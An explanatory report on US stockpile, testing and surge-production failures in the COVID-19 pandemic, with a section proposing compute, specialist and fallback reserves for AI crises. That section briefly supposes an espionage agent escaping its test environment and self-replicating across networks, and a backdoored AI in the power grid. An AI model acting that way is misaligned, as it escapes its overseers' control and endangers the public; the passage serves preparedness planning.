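# Stockpile, testing and surge production failures in COVID-19, and what an emergency reserve for AI crises would hold

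## What ran short in 2020 and what a surge inventory is

A surge inventory is all the goods, capacity, contracts, people and procedures that a government, company or hospital holds or arranges in advance so that an emergency response can grow quickly. The best-known American example is the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and medical supplies for emergencies. When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the stockpile held too few N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter at least 95% of airborne particles under the US test standard). Some of the ventilators it supplied did not work. The first federal test for the virus failed in some of the laboratories that received it. The government used an emergency production law only after hospitals had begun to run short of supplies.

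Researchers who study AI emergencies have since proposed similar reserves, but there is much less agreement on what these should contain than on what a medical stockpile should contain.

### January to September 2020

China attributed a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan to a new coronavirus on 7 January 2020. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began work on a diagnostic test in mid-January. The first confirmed US case came on 20 January, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), or on 21 January, according to FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021). HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January.

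In February CDC sent test kits to public health laboratories. Within days some laboratories reported that they could not get the kit to perform as specified, and a working kit was not ready until the end of the month.

Federal agencies largely waited until mid-March to place bulk orders for respirators and ventilators, according to an Associated Press review of purchasing contracts carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). HHS placed its first bulk order for N95 respirators on 12 March and larger ones on 21 March, Fortune (2020) reported, with no big deliveries due before the end of April. Staff at the national stockpile shipped about 90% of their pandemic supplies between 11 and 24 March, and by the middle of the month they had requests for millions of items they did not have, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond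 Effectively* (2023). Courthouse News reported that some state and local officials said they had received broken ventilators and ten-year-old masks with dry rot.

President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and on 18 March the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of the response in place of HHS. Fortune reported that for nearly a month Trump rejected calls to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order companies to make more respirators and ventilators, before he relented. The 1950 law lets a president put government orders first and fund new production. *Defense Production Act* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists 43 contracts and agreements between March and September, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies used the act or similar powers for medical supplies. Officials told GAO that by September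 suppliers had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on priority orders. Respirator supplies recovered more slowly. That month, GAO relayed FEMA's estimate that medical supply would not catch up with demand until January 2021, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### Who was responsible for what

Under the plans in force at the start of 2020, HHS led the federal response to a pandemic. One of its divisions, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), decided what left the stockpile's warehouses. CDC had managed the stockpile from 1999 until October 2018, when ASPR took over. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the transfer was still incomplete when the pandemic began.

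Four groups shared the work of testing. CDC has historically developed the first test for a new disease and supplied it to the public health laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to grant an emergency use authorization, its permission to use an unapproved medical product in an emergency, before CDC could distribute the kits. Each public health laboratory then had to verify the kit on its own premises before testing patients with it. Commercial manufacturers were to provide large-scale testing later. This sequence was weak at the start because, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CDC's own certified laboratory was the only one in the country able to test human samples until the public health laboratories could verify the kit.

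FEMA coordinates federal disaster relief. Planners had expected it to support HHS in a pandemic, and it had never led a national pandemic response since its founding in 1979. After 18 March it took over HHS's task forces and the job of dividing scarce supplies among states that all wanted them at once. A small group of senior FEMA, HHS and CDC officials made the main operational decisions, and FEMA later found that staff often did not know how or when to bring a matter to that group. The change of lead agency also disrupted communication with the states.

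States and hospitals were supposed to be the first line of supply, and the stockpile was meant to supplement and resupply state and local stores once an emergency had exhausted them. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found that states had not maintained their own stockpiles and that hospitals generally bought "just in time", holding only enough to meet current demand. This saves money in ordinary years, but in 2020 it left hospitals seeking protective equipment from paint stores, auto body suppliers and beauty salons. By April, the National Governors Association was noting that states and the federal government were competing for the same goods.

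HHS had some warning of these problems from Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise it ran in August 2019 that simulated an outbreak of a new avian influenza. Participants were unclear about which federal agency was to do what. ASPR circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first US cases.

### The four forms of a surge inventory

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that stockpile staff distributed their supplies effectively and followed established procedures, but the stockpile still could not meet demand. A stockpile eventually runs out, and the country lacked the surge capacity to resupply it. Surge capacity is the ability to raise output or staffing well above the normal level within a stated time. The time limit matters because a factory that needs a year to triple its output does not help with a shortage that peaks in six weeks.

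**Stored goods** are the quickest form of surge inventory to use. The federal stockpile keeps 12-hour push packages, which are transport-ready containers of varied supplies held at sites around the country, and a "managed inventory" from which staff later send more targeted items. Stored goods are finite, they age, and planners must guess in advance what will be needed. Before 2020, those guesses centred on influenza and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack.

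**Idle capacity** means machines, production lines or computers that their owner keeps free or can turn to other work at short notice. The United States had little for protective equipment and had to look for it during the emergency. FEMA and its partner agencies paired medical manufacturers with companies that had spare factory space. The FEMA office that handled offers from business grew from 4 staff to 48 and received more than 8,000 inputs and offers. Many companies complained that no one ever followed up. The economy plainly had some usable capacity, but nobody had catalogued it.

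**Contracts that can be activated** set the price, quantity and delivery time in advance, so the buyer only has to place the order in an emergency. A retainer contract also pays a supplier or expert in advance to be available within a set time. The stockpile's general purchasing power is a poorer substitute, because it lets staff buy items they do not hold, but only on the terms the market offers at the time, which were bad in March 2020. Under Title I of the DPA, a supplier must fill a rated order before its other orders, which gives the government priority but does not by itself increase the factory's capacity.

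**Trained people** are the form of surge inventory that planners most easily overlook, perhaps because they are not physical stock. A reserve corps is made up of people in other jobs whom the government has already vetted and trained and can call into service. Recruiting after an emergency has started is slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) puts the usual time for federal hiring at three to six months, even under expedited hiring authorities.

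### Why lead time decides which form is needed

Lead time is the time from an order or activation until usable supply arrives. Test kits reached laboratories in February 2020, but for laboratories that could not verify them, the lead time continued until they had a corrected kit.

Take a household whose boiler breaks down in winter. It has a wood stove, which burns ten logs a day. If the family has a service contract under which an engineer comes within two days, it needs 20 logs in the shed. Without the contract the repair takes two weeks, and it needs 140. If a firewood merchant can deliver within three days, 30 logs and an account with the merchant will do, however long the engineer takes. In each case the amount to store follows from one multiplication:

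stock needed = use per day during the emergency × days until the next source delivers

An emergency stockpile has to hold whatever will be needed before new supplies can arrive. Arrangements with suppliers can cover later needs, and they usually cost less than a full stockpile. The reserve also needs people who know how to use the supplies.

The same calculation applies to the respirator orders of March 2020. The first bulk order was placed on 12 March, about seven weeks before the end of April, so a stockpile meant to bridge that gap would have had to last seven weeks at pandemic rates of use. Ordering earlier has the same effect as storing more. If HHS had placed its first order on 31 January, when it declared the public health emergency, and suppliers had needed the same seven weeks, the big deliveries would have arrived around 20 March. It is doubtful that suppliers could have delivered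 that quickly, because demand in China was already rising in February and supplies from there were shrinking.

Faster transport also shortens the wait, provided there are goods to load. FEMA's Project Airbridge, which ran 249 cargo flights between 29 March and 30 June, cut the journey from manufacturer to customer from 30–45 days by sea to about 5. A planner cannot rely on fast transport or on the lead times of a normal year, because in a worldwide emergency everyone orders at once. The Crimson Contagion exercise had concluded that world production of protective equipment would fall short and that countries would keep their supplies for their own citizens.

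### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is a fast-moving emergency that the misuse, malfunction, theft or sudden loss of an AI system causes or makes worse. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, likewise build their idea of preparedness around time-sensitive emergencies, which sets these apart from slower harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs. The Institute for Law & AI's study describes seven scenarios that its contributors consider plausible within two to five years. Three of them show how different such crises could be:

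- Hackers steal the weights of a model with strong biological design skills (the file of learned numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it) and spread them online.
- An autonomous agent that an intelligence service built for cyber espionage breaks out of its test environment and copies itself across networks in several countries.
- A hostile state hides a backdoor in an AI system inside critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and the operators can neither trust the system nor switch it off at once without disrupting the service.

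The study dates from November 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, and assigns no probabilities. Its contributors also chose scenarios partly because outside AI experts could help in them, so the list is weak evidence about which crisis will come. It is more useful for identifying what responders would lack.

The first of the three reserves that would meet this need is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Investigators would need it to examine a suspect model, and defenders would need it to run their own AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that with enough coordination AI can let defenders find and repair weaknesses at machine speed.

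The most detailed proposal is for a reserve of specialists. CNAS (2025), another Washington policy institute, observes that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the government's own teams are small and overextended, and it recommends a national reserve corps and retainer contracts.

The remaining reserve consists of fallback systems, which keep a service running when the AI system it depends on is unavailable or can't be trusted. The need is clearest in the power grid scenario.

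These reserves, like logs and engineers, differ in how soon they must be available. Grid operators who discover a backdoor may have only hours to respond, so their fallback must already be in place and their staff must already know how to use it. Specialists could be useful if they arrived within days or weeks, which might be possible with a reserve corps or a retainer but not with ordinary hiring. Compute probably falls somewhere in between, depending on how fast a cloud provider can clear other customers' work off its machines. The comparison with medical supplies is limited because a respirator keeps for years in a warehouse, whereas unused computing time can't be stored and an AI specialist's knowledge can become outdated faster than a mask's rubber degrades.

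A pandemic planner first decides what to stock and how much, and the federal mask purchases are the case to study for this. The planner then has to keep the stock usable and deliver it, as with the ventilators, produce a test that does not yet exist, order factories to produce, and reserve factory capacity early enough to avoid buying in a hurry. A planner for AI crises first works out what a crisis would use up, then holds compute in reserve, secures priority access to cloud computing and AI models through contracts and law, builds a reserve of specialists, and prepares fallback systems. The last job is to size the whole reserve, fund it, and test whether it delivers in time.

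## Deciding what to stock and how much: masks in the US national stockpile

Before 2020, experts from several federal agencies reviewed the contents of the Strategic National Stockpile each year as members of the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), which HHS founded in 2006. A medical countermeasure is any drug, vaccine, device or supply for use against a health threat, such as anthrax vaccine or rubber gloves. PHEMCE recommended what to hold and how much, and the stockpile's staff bought what the budget allowed.

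### How officials chose the contents

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) sets out the procedure. Ten teams of specialists took part, seven of them each covering one group of threats. The specialists ranked every product on five weighted criteria:

- **Criticality:** how much the product mattered for people's health in the emergency scenarios
- **Flexibility:** whether it also worked against other threats
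- **Performance:** how well it worked
- **Sustainability:** how easy and cheap it was to maintain
- **Usability:** how readily staff could use it

PHEMCE's leaders used the ranking to recommend which items to stock and how many. Each quantity came from a threat assessment and a scenario, such as the number of people who would need treatment after an attack. The stockpile's staff then wrote a spending plan, and senior HHS officials decided what to give up when the budget could not cover everything.

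The federal budget cycle made this process slow. The 2016 review covered the stock in March 2016, ASPR finished it in May 2017, and its recommendations applied to purchases in fiscal year 2019. ASPR then reorganised PHEMCE, and no one there had the job of completing the reviews. There were no reviews in 2017, 2018 or 2019, and staff kept following the 2016 recommendations when they bought supplies.

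The HHS Office of Inspector General counts this lapse among the reasons for the shortages of 2020, but it probably mattered little for masks. With a three-year lag, the missing 2017 review would have guided purchases for fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019, about three months before the first US case. Even while PHEMCE was still meeting, the HHS strategy it wrote for 2017 and 2018 listed no contracts specifically for protective equipment.

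Money was the tighter limit. The stockpile had about $600 million a year, according to *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, a March 2020 Washington Post report reprinted in The Press Democrat. Staff first set aside money for fixed costs such as utilities, security and wages. GAO found that costs other than products took about a third of total spending in recent years. While CDC ran the stockpile, its officials could not ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes. Another HHS office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, helped companies develop products and then bought them for the stockpile. Each new product added to running costs because the stockpile had to store and replace it.

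Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief money. GAO calculated that nearly $3.5 billion of this went to products against anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1%, went to personal protective equipment.

Stockpile officials gave GAO several reasons for the imbalance. Anthrax and smallpox had been priorities for years, and products against them already existed, while those for many other threats were still in development. The products also expire, an anthrax vaccine after four years and a smallpox antiviral pill after seven, and hardly anyone else buys them. One manufacturer made four of the anthrax and smallpox products, and the US government was its main customer for them. HHS spent $1.7 billion on these four in those seven years. The 2016 review had given them priority to keep their production going,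 so HHS was paying to keep a supplier in business as well as to buy doses.

### The N95 stock from 2006 to 2020

The stockpile bought its large store of N95 respirators with extra money from Congress for pandemic influenza. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in 2006 that HHS would spend $162 million on supplies including 100 million N95s, 50 million surgical masks and 6,000 ventilators. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2017) put the purchase at 104 million N95s and 52 million facemasks.

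Buying on this scale disrupted supplies to hospitals. *Massive stockpiling causes spot shortages of N95 respirators*, a trade press article from the time of the build-up, reported that some hospitals had not received their regular orders. Hospitals that switched to another model had to repeat the fit test, which checks that a respirator seals against the wearer's face.

Three years later, the H1N1 influenza pandemic used up most of the stockpile's N95s. The Press Democrat reported that the stockpile sent out 85 million, while Patel and colleagues put the share at 75%, which would be 78 million of the original 104 million. That left between 19 and 26 million.

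In mid-2009 the International Safety Equipment Association, which represents manufacturers who stood to gain from new orders, called for immediate restocking. A federally funded 2010 report by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, which had no masks to sell, also recommended that the stockpile replace its masks for future events. Officials did not restore the stock to anywhere near its former size.

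The published figures for early 2020 differ mainly because they count different things:

- GAO gives 12.6 million N95s on hand in December 2019, and separately 30.8 million surgical or procedural masks.
- HHS said in early March 2020 that it had about 12 million N95s, with another 5 million past their expiry date.
- Biesecker (2020), in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*, gives about 13 million N95s at the start of the crisis.
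- The inspector general's figure of about 12 million is for N95s that staff shipped in March, after they had kept some supplies back for federal medical teams.

Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, told a Senate committee that the stockpile held 35 million N95s. That was a mistake, and health officials corrected it.

The estimate of 3.5 billion has a similar problem. It covers only N95s, but news reports compared it with the stockpile's 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks combined, and concluded that the country had about 1% of what it needed. *Potential Demand for Respirators and Surgical Masks During a Hypothetical Influenza Pandemic* (Carias, Rainisch and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many respirators health and emergency workers would use, and counted surgical masks for patients separately. The stockpile's N95s alone were less than 0.4% of the 3.5 billion needed.

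*Mask or no mask for COVID-19*, which summarises the results, gives 3.5 billion as the top of a base case that starts at 1.7 billion, for an outbreak infecting 20% to 30% of the population. The intermediate case runs from 2.6 to 4.3 billion, and the maximum is 7.3 billion. Demand is hard to estimate even for a single hospital. Wedlock, O'Shea and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated number of N95 respirators needed for healthcare workers in acute-care hospitals*, modelled a hospital with 400 admissions a month, two of them COVID-19 patients, and estimated that caring for those two would take 113 respirators (95% range 50 to 229).

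### Foreign supply, just-in-time buying and the officials' defence

In October 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General published an audit of the stockpile's performance from January to June 2020. The auditors traced much of the shortage to decisions made outside the stockpile's warehouses. The country relied on foreign manufacturers for masks and other supplies, although official reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola response had stressed the need for domestic production. Manufacturers and hospitals both bought "just in time", and manufacturers held as little raw material as they could, which left very little slack in the supply chain.

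The stockpile was the obvious place to hold masks, but its purchasing policy discouraged buying them. PHEMCE considered commercial availability, and staff tended to buy less of anything the market normally sold.

Greg Burel, who had directed the stockpile, defended this policy before a Senate committee in June 2020. He explained that there was not enough money for everything, so PHEMCE had recommended against buying products, such as protective equipment, that the market could generally supply. The stockpile concentrated on items that nobody could obtain quickly in an emergency.

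The argument is sound for anthrax vaccine. Without a government buyer there might be no manufacturer, and then no amount of emergency spending would produce a dose in time. The argument is much weaker for masks, because it depends on the market still being able to deliver in an emergency. After an anthrax attack on one city, officials can bring in supplies from the rest of the country. In a pandemic, hospitals at home and abroad all want the same product in the same month. Patel and colleagues, including Burel, drew this distinction in 2017 and reported that the backlog of N95 orders in 2009 had reached two to three years. Officials therefore had good evidence, a decade before COVID-19, that respirators could become unobtainable.

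A shortage of money explains some of the decision, though probably less than the officials claimed. Most respirators have a shelf life of about five years. If HHS had repeated its $162 million purchase of 2006 every five years, ventilators included, it would have spent about $32 million a year at the same prices, or 5% of the stockpile's budget, plus storage. That money would have had to come from elsewhere in the budget, and reviewers were already proposing to save money by holding less anthrax vaccine and, in 2015, fewer antibiotics, according to an HHS budget report quoted by GAO. Still, a budget of $600 million could have supported far more than 12.6 million N95s, though not 3.5 billion, which might have cost more than $5 billion at 2006 prices.

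The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations, including that ASPR account for foreign supply and just-in-time inventories when it plans each year's purchases. ASPR agreed outright with two of the six, and the office has since listed all of them as implemented, the last in January 2025. Some were easier to satisfy than others, such as one that asked ASPR to "work to increase" the stockpile's annual funding, which ASPR could do without getting an increase.

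### How large a stock would have been enough

Patel and colleagues describe a stockpile as a way to meet the first demands of an outbreak while manufacturers raise production. The stock must therefore be large enough to cover the worst shortfall that builds up before new supply catches up with demand:

stock needed = the largest value reached, at any point in the emergency, by (total demand so far − total new supply so far)

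The household with the broken boiler in the previous section was a simple case because it had no new supply while it waited. Factories already make respirators in normal times, and that output meets part of the need. The shortfall grows every day that use exceeds supply, so the stock has to last until supply matches use.

For N95s the calculation needs a rate of demand, a rate of supply and a lead time. Take the 3.5 billion respirators and spread them evenly over one year, which gives about 292 million a month. Patel and colleagues put routine US production at 1.5 billion a year, or 125 million a month. The shortfall therefore grows by about 167 million a month. Suppose that output stays at its old level for the whole lead time and then rises at once to meet demand:

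- With a lead time of three months, the stock must hold 3 × 167 million, or 500 million respirators.
- With a lead time of nine months, it must hold 9 × 167 million, or 1.5 billion.

By this estimate, the 12.6 million N95s in the stockpile in December 2019 would have lasted a little over two days, and the 104 million it held in 2006 would have lasted about 19 days.

Each of these assumptions is open to question, and changing them moves the answer a good deal.

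| Assumption | Stock for 3 months' lead time | Stock for 9 months' lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 3.5 billion over a year, all normal output goes to health workers | 500 million | 1.5 billion |
| The same, but output climbs steadily throughout the lead time | 250 million | 750 million |
| The same as the first row, but ordinary users go on taking all normal output | 875 million | 2.6 billion |
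| Demand of 3.5 billion within six months, all normal output goes to health workers | 1.4 billion | 2.75 billion |

The third row matters because other industries also use N95s, and hospitals use them for other diseases. The fourth row is included because Carias and colleagues estimated the need during an outbreak, which may be over in much less than a year. With a nine-month lead time, the shortfall in that row stops growing after six months, when the outbreak ends, so the new production arrives too late to help. The rule therefore uses the largest shortfall at any point rather than the shortfall on the day the factories are ready.

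The wait for supply to catch up with demand in 2020 looks closer to nine months than three. That September, FEMA expected medical supply to meet demand in January 2021, ten months after HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s. By September, HHS had also announced a plan to buy 500 million N95s over 18 months. That happens to equal the three-month stock, but the plan came after the shortage had begun.

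Planners would have struggled to do this calculation properly before 2020 because the government lacked the figures. In 2009 federal officials did not know how many respirators each manufacturer normally made or how many more it could make. Orders were a poor guide to demand because hospitals bought ahead of need, and when delivery times stretched from two weeks to ten, some ordered from several vendors, hoping each would deliver some of what they wanted. Manufacturers could not tell which orders were duplicates and risked expanding their factories for customers who would later cancel. In 2019 Congress tried to close part of this gap by requiring the annual reviews to consider manufacturing capacity, but GAO found that the reviews for 2020 and 2021 assumed unlimited manufacturing and money.

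After the first wave, a federal working group chose a simpler target of a 90-day supply, which it set at 300 million N95s. That many masks would cover the shortfall in the first row of the table for about 55 days. The stock passed the target and stood at 626 million in February 2022. ASPR reported that the stock had exceeded 750 million before the government began giving N95s to the public, and that 350 million would remain for health workers afterwards.

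The cost of such a store depends mostly on the lead time. Respirators in the 2006 package cost no more than $1.62 each, since the $162 million also paid for other goods. At that price, the 500 million respirators needed for a three-month lead time would cost up to $810 million, or about $160 million a year over a five-year shelf life. The 1.5 billion needed for nine months would cost about $490 million a year, which is four-fifths of the stockpile's old budget. Each month cut from the lead time would save up to $54 million a year on respirators, plus any savings on warehouses. If an arrangement with a manufacturer could cut a month for less than that, it would be a better buy than the extra stock.

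### Rotating stock and reusable respirators

The managers of a static stockpile must throw away whatever is not used before it expires. If they hold 500 million respirators with a five-year shelf life, they must discard and replace 100 million a year.

One alternative is to keep the reserve inside the ordinary supply chain. Hospitals or their distributors hold more respirators than they need, use the oldest first and replace them with new ones, so little of the stock expires. Patel and colleagues suggest building up such a reserve by buying 20% of the target each year for five years, then starting to replace the oldest part in the sixth. This makes costs predictable, and buying slowly is less likely to cause a shortage like the one hospitals met during the build-up to 104 million. Larger regular orders also give factories a reason to maintain more capacity. Hospitals that buy more may receive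 more in a shortage, because some distributors ration supplies according to what each customer bought in earlier years. Hospital staff will also have already tested the reserve's models for fit, which was not always true of the models that the stockpile sent out in 2009.

The volumes seem manageable. About 100 million respirators would have to leave the reserve each year, and the US normally produces 15 times that many, although hospitals account for only part of normal use.

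ASPR officials told GAO that rotation through a vendor generally costs more than storage for protective equipment, which is cheap and keeps for years. They thought it worthwhile for an expensive drug with a short shelf life. The stockpile had ended its earlier rotation contracts in 2017 because officials found that they either cost too much or did little for preparedness. The officials also said that the stockpile had no legal authority to sell its goods. It could give masks away or let them expire, but it could not recover any of their price by selling them to hospitals before they expired. A national strategy of September 2021 called for the stockpile to rotate products into the commercial market before they expire, which would be difficult without that authority.

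Rotation also means that many separate owners hold the masks. A hospital under financial pressure may let its reserve run down, and one that has kept its reserve may not want to share it with a city where the outbreak is worse. With a federal store, officials can send the masks wherever they choose.

Reusable respirators reduce the number of masks a stockpile needs. An elastomeric respirator is a rubber-like half mask with replaceable filters, which a worker can clean and wear again. *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic*, which describes a supply plan from 2009, assumed that relying on disposable N95s alone would be too expensive or, in a global shortage, impossible. The planners chose to give elastomeric masks with three sets of filters to staff with long exposure, such as doctors, nurses and respiratory technicians. They estimated needing about 1,000 masks for every 50,000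 patients their health system served. Scaled up to a population of 330 million, that is 6.6 million masks and about 20 million sets of filters, compared with 500 million disposable respirators for a three-month lead time. The comparison is rough, because other workers would still need protection and three sets of filters might not last through a long outbreak, but the reusable stock would still be smaller even if these estimates were considerably wrong.

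*Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* makes a similar case from history, stating that every pandemic threat of the previous 20 years had led to local or global shortages of disposable N95s. The researchers had an interest in this claim because they were developing a reusable respirator, but the H1N1 and COVID-19 shortages support it.

The difficulty with elastomeric masks is getting hospitals to use them. Somebody has to clean the masks between patients, and staff need fit tests and practice. Patel and colleagues found that during the Ebola response, hospitals were reluctant to switch from the brands they had trained on, and parts of one manufacturer's respirators did not fit another's. Some staff thought changing to a different type lowered standards. A hospital that first uses elastomeric masks during an outbreak will probably meet the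 same resistance, so the masks need to be in regular use beforehand, at least in the wards that would receive the first patients.

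## Keeping stock usable and getting it delivered: ventilators

Ventilators, which push air and oxygen into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone, need regular servicing in storage, while masks need little more than a dry shelf until they expire. By 2020 the federal stockpile owned about four times as many ventilators as in 2008, but some of those it sent out did not work. HHS had still not received a cheap model that it had been trying to buy for more than a decade.

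### How many ventilators worked

An HHS official put the federal stockpile at 16,600 ventilators in March 2020, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The government's secret ventilator stockpile is nowhere near enough to fight the coronavirus* (2020). That was about a tenth of the number in the ordinary medical system. AHA Data's *Ventilator Fact Sheet* gives a lower figure of 12,000 to 13,000, based on public reports, and The Washington Times (2020) reported a FEMA count of 9,404 on 1 April. FEMA had sent about 7,000 ventilators to the states by then, and including them brings its count to about 16,400, close to the HHS figure.

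According to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020), 2,109 ventilators were out of service. If these were in addition to the 16,600, the stockpile held about 18,700 machines, and 11% of them were unusable.

Vyaire Medical, which makes one of the stockpile's three ventilator models, serviced some of the machines until its contract ran out in late August 2019. HHS chose another company, Agiliti, to take over, and Agiliti says it received the contract on 30 September, a month later. The previous contractor protested within days, and the stockpile's managers stopped the work and terminated the new contract while they reviewed it. Agiliti won again, but it did not get the $38 million job until late January 2020. Its chief executive told The New York Times that he did not know who had been responsible for the machines in the meantime, "or if anybody was".

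Manufacturers recommend servicing ventilators every two years, according to ASPR's *SNS-held Ventilator Maintenance*. If the due dates are spread evenly, a five-month gap in servicing leaves 5/24 of them, or about 21%, overdue. The share out of service in 2020 was smaller, perhaps because the contract did not cover every model.

A ventilator overdue for maintenance may still work, and it is unclear how many faults the missed maintenance caused. California reported that 170 ventilators had arrived broken, while HHS maintained that the problems were limited to external batteries. A Vyaire vice president thought the machines hospitals were calling about had probably missed their maintenance but were not "fundamentally broken". A 2018 study by CDC and FDA had already raised concerns about the batteries, the Center for Public Integrity reported, and one of the three models had been out of production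 since 2006. Replacing a battery is a minor repair, but the hospital needs a working one on the day the ventilator arrives.

### What a ventilator needs besides the machine

Some ventilators came out of storage without oxygen hoses. A hospital also needs tubing to connect the machine to the patient, an oxygen supply, reliable electricity, and sedatives, because most patients cannot tolerate a breathing tube while fully awake. Above all it needs staff who can set the machine, watch the patient and later wean the patient off it. Whichever of these runs out first sets the limit:

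patients treated = the smallest number that the working machines, tubing, oxygen, power, drugs or staff can support

Suppose a hospital receives 20 ventilators, of which 18 work. It has tubing for 30 patients, sedatives for 15 and staff for 8. It can treat only 8 patients, even if it receives 20 more ventilators.

In 2015 federal researchers estimated that American hospitals had the expertise and equipment to safely put only about 50,000 additional patients on ventilators. The stockpile's 16,600 machines were well below that number, so a larger stock would probably have helped the country as a whole. A Johns Hopkins study estimated that up to 742,000 patients would need ventilators in a severe pandemic, but hospitals would not have had the staff to run most of the machines in a stockpile that large.

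Local limits on ventilator use take effect sooner than national ones. Many small rural hospitals lack the staff to care for ventilated patients for long and normally transfer them to cities. The Defense Department offered 1,065 of its own ventilators in 2020, but using them required special training.

### The Newport contract

HHS wanted a simpler machine partly because trained staff were scarce. In 2008 its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) asked for bids on a portable ventilator that inexperienced staff could use and that would ideally cost less than $2,000, according to ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic*. Bidders had to show that they could obtain the parts for at least 1,700 machines a month and 10,000 in six months, and to promise that they would honour government contracts during a pandemic.

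In September 2010 BARDA chose Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian manufacturer. The contract was worth $6.4 million according to ProPublica, and $6.7 million over three years according to the government's announcement, published in Infection Control Today as *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators*. The price limit was now $3,000 a machine, DOTmed reported, when full-featured portable ventilators cost $6,000 to $30,000. The planned purchase was 40,000 machines, according to ProMarket's *The Danger of No Antitrust Enforcement*.

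Covidien, a much larger company that already sold ventilators, bought Newport for $108 million in May 2012. It cut staff and asked the machine's lead designer to finish the project with no staff under him, and he left for another job. Covidien also asked for more money, and BARDA added almost $2 million. According to Whooley (2020), in *Medtronic responds to NY Times story about failed ventilator contract*, Covidien had delivered no ventilators by 2014 and wanted to leave the contract, and the government cancelled it.

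One explanation is that Covidien wanted to protect its own ventilators. Two economists raised the concern that its purchase of Newport was a "killer acquisition", meaning one made to shut down a competing product, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Did an 8-year-old merger cause today's ventilator shortage*. A typical ventilator sold for around $10,000, so Newport's cheaper design could have threatened Covidien's sales, but only if Newport had also sold it to hospitals, since machines in a federal warehouse take no customers away from a hospital model. Covidien executives reportedly called the project "not sufficiently profitable", which could be a reason to drop it even without a competing product to protect. Star Tribune's *Medtronic cooperating with federal investigation into ventilator competition* reports that federal officials investigated the question.

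Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, blames the ventilator itself, saying that Covidien found "significant gaps" between what Newport had promised and what it could deliver, could not get close to the target cost, and did not obtain the FDA approval for newborns that the contract required. Medtronic (2020) also says it did not know about the contract at the time, so its account is second-hand, and it had a reputation to defend.

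A 2019 contract provides some independent evidence on cost. HHS agreed to pay Philips $3,280 per unit for a similar ventilator, which is less than $3,000 in 2010 dollars. Another manufacturer was therefore willing to accept roughly the target price, although this does not prove that anyone could have built Newport's design for it.

The available evidence does not settle Covidien's motive, but the government's weakness is clearer. BARDA had only one developer and no effective way to make the new owner finish the work. A former senior official told ProPublica that BARDA had previously dealt with companies that "changed hands and changed priorities", so it could have planned for the problem.

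### The Philips contract

BARDA started again in 2014 with a $13.8 million contract for Philips' American subsidiary, Respironics, to develop a ventilator for the stockpile. The contract included an option to buy 10,000 for $32.8 million. FDA cleared the machine, the Trilogy Evo Universal, in July 2019, and HHS ordered all 10,000 that September. At the end of March 2020, the stockpile had none of them. Philips was selling more expensive commercial versions around the world, and one dealer on Staten Island had just raised its price from $12,495 to $17,154.

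The machine had FDA clearance, so technical failure cannot explain this delay. The contract terms explain more of it. According to ProPublica, Philips had almost a year to deliver the first machine and until September 2022 to deliver the last. Fierce Biotech's *House Democrats say Trump administration overpaid for Philips ventilators by $500M* reports instead that the White House moved the deadline to September 2022 only in March 2020, after several earlier extensions. In both accounts, the government agreed to dates too late to be of much use in the emergency. HHS also let Philips make the commercial versions first.

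HHS also missed a chance to speed up deliveries. On 21 January 2020 a Philips official wrote to ask whether to "expect a need to accelerate any shipments", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS overpaid $500M for ventilators, House oversight panel says*. Nobody answered until March. ProPublica reports that stockpile officials did approach Philips in February, but the agreement they reached on 10 March required delivery only "as soon as possible".

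Filling the order by the end of March would have taken at least half of the ventilators Philips made from mid-September on. The company made about 500 ventilators of all types a week in 2019 and 1,000 a week in early 2020, or at most about 20,000 over that period. If it had started on 21 January, the order would have taken all of its output for ten weeks. Both estimates are optimistic, because Philips had never mass-produced the stockpile version and said it would first need time-consuming trial runs. A hospital ventilator also has 650 parts from more than 100 suppliers. HHS instead ordered costlier hospital models from Philips under one of the emergency production contracts of April 2020.

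### How states asked for ventilators and what they received

GAO describes the normal procedure in a May 2024 report on the stockpile. When local stocks are running out, a governor or senior health official asks an HHS or CDC operations centre, or one of ASPR's regional coordinators, for supplies. Federal officials consider what the state already has, what it could buy and what is in the stockpile, then send all, some or none of the supplies requested. The state receives the goods at a large site such as an aircraft hangar and distributes them to hospitals.

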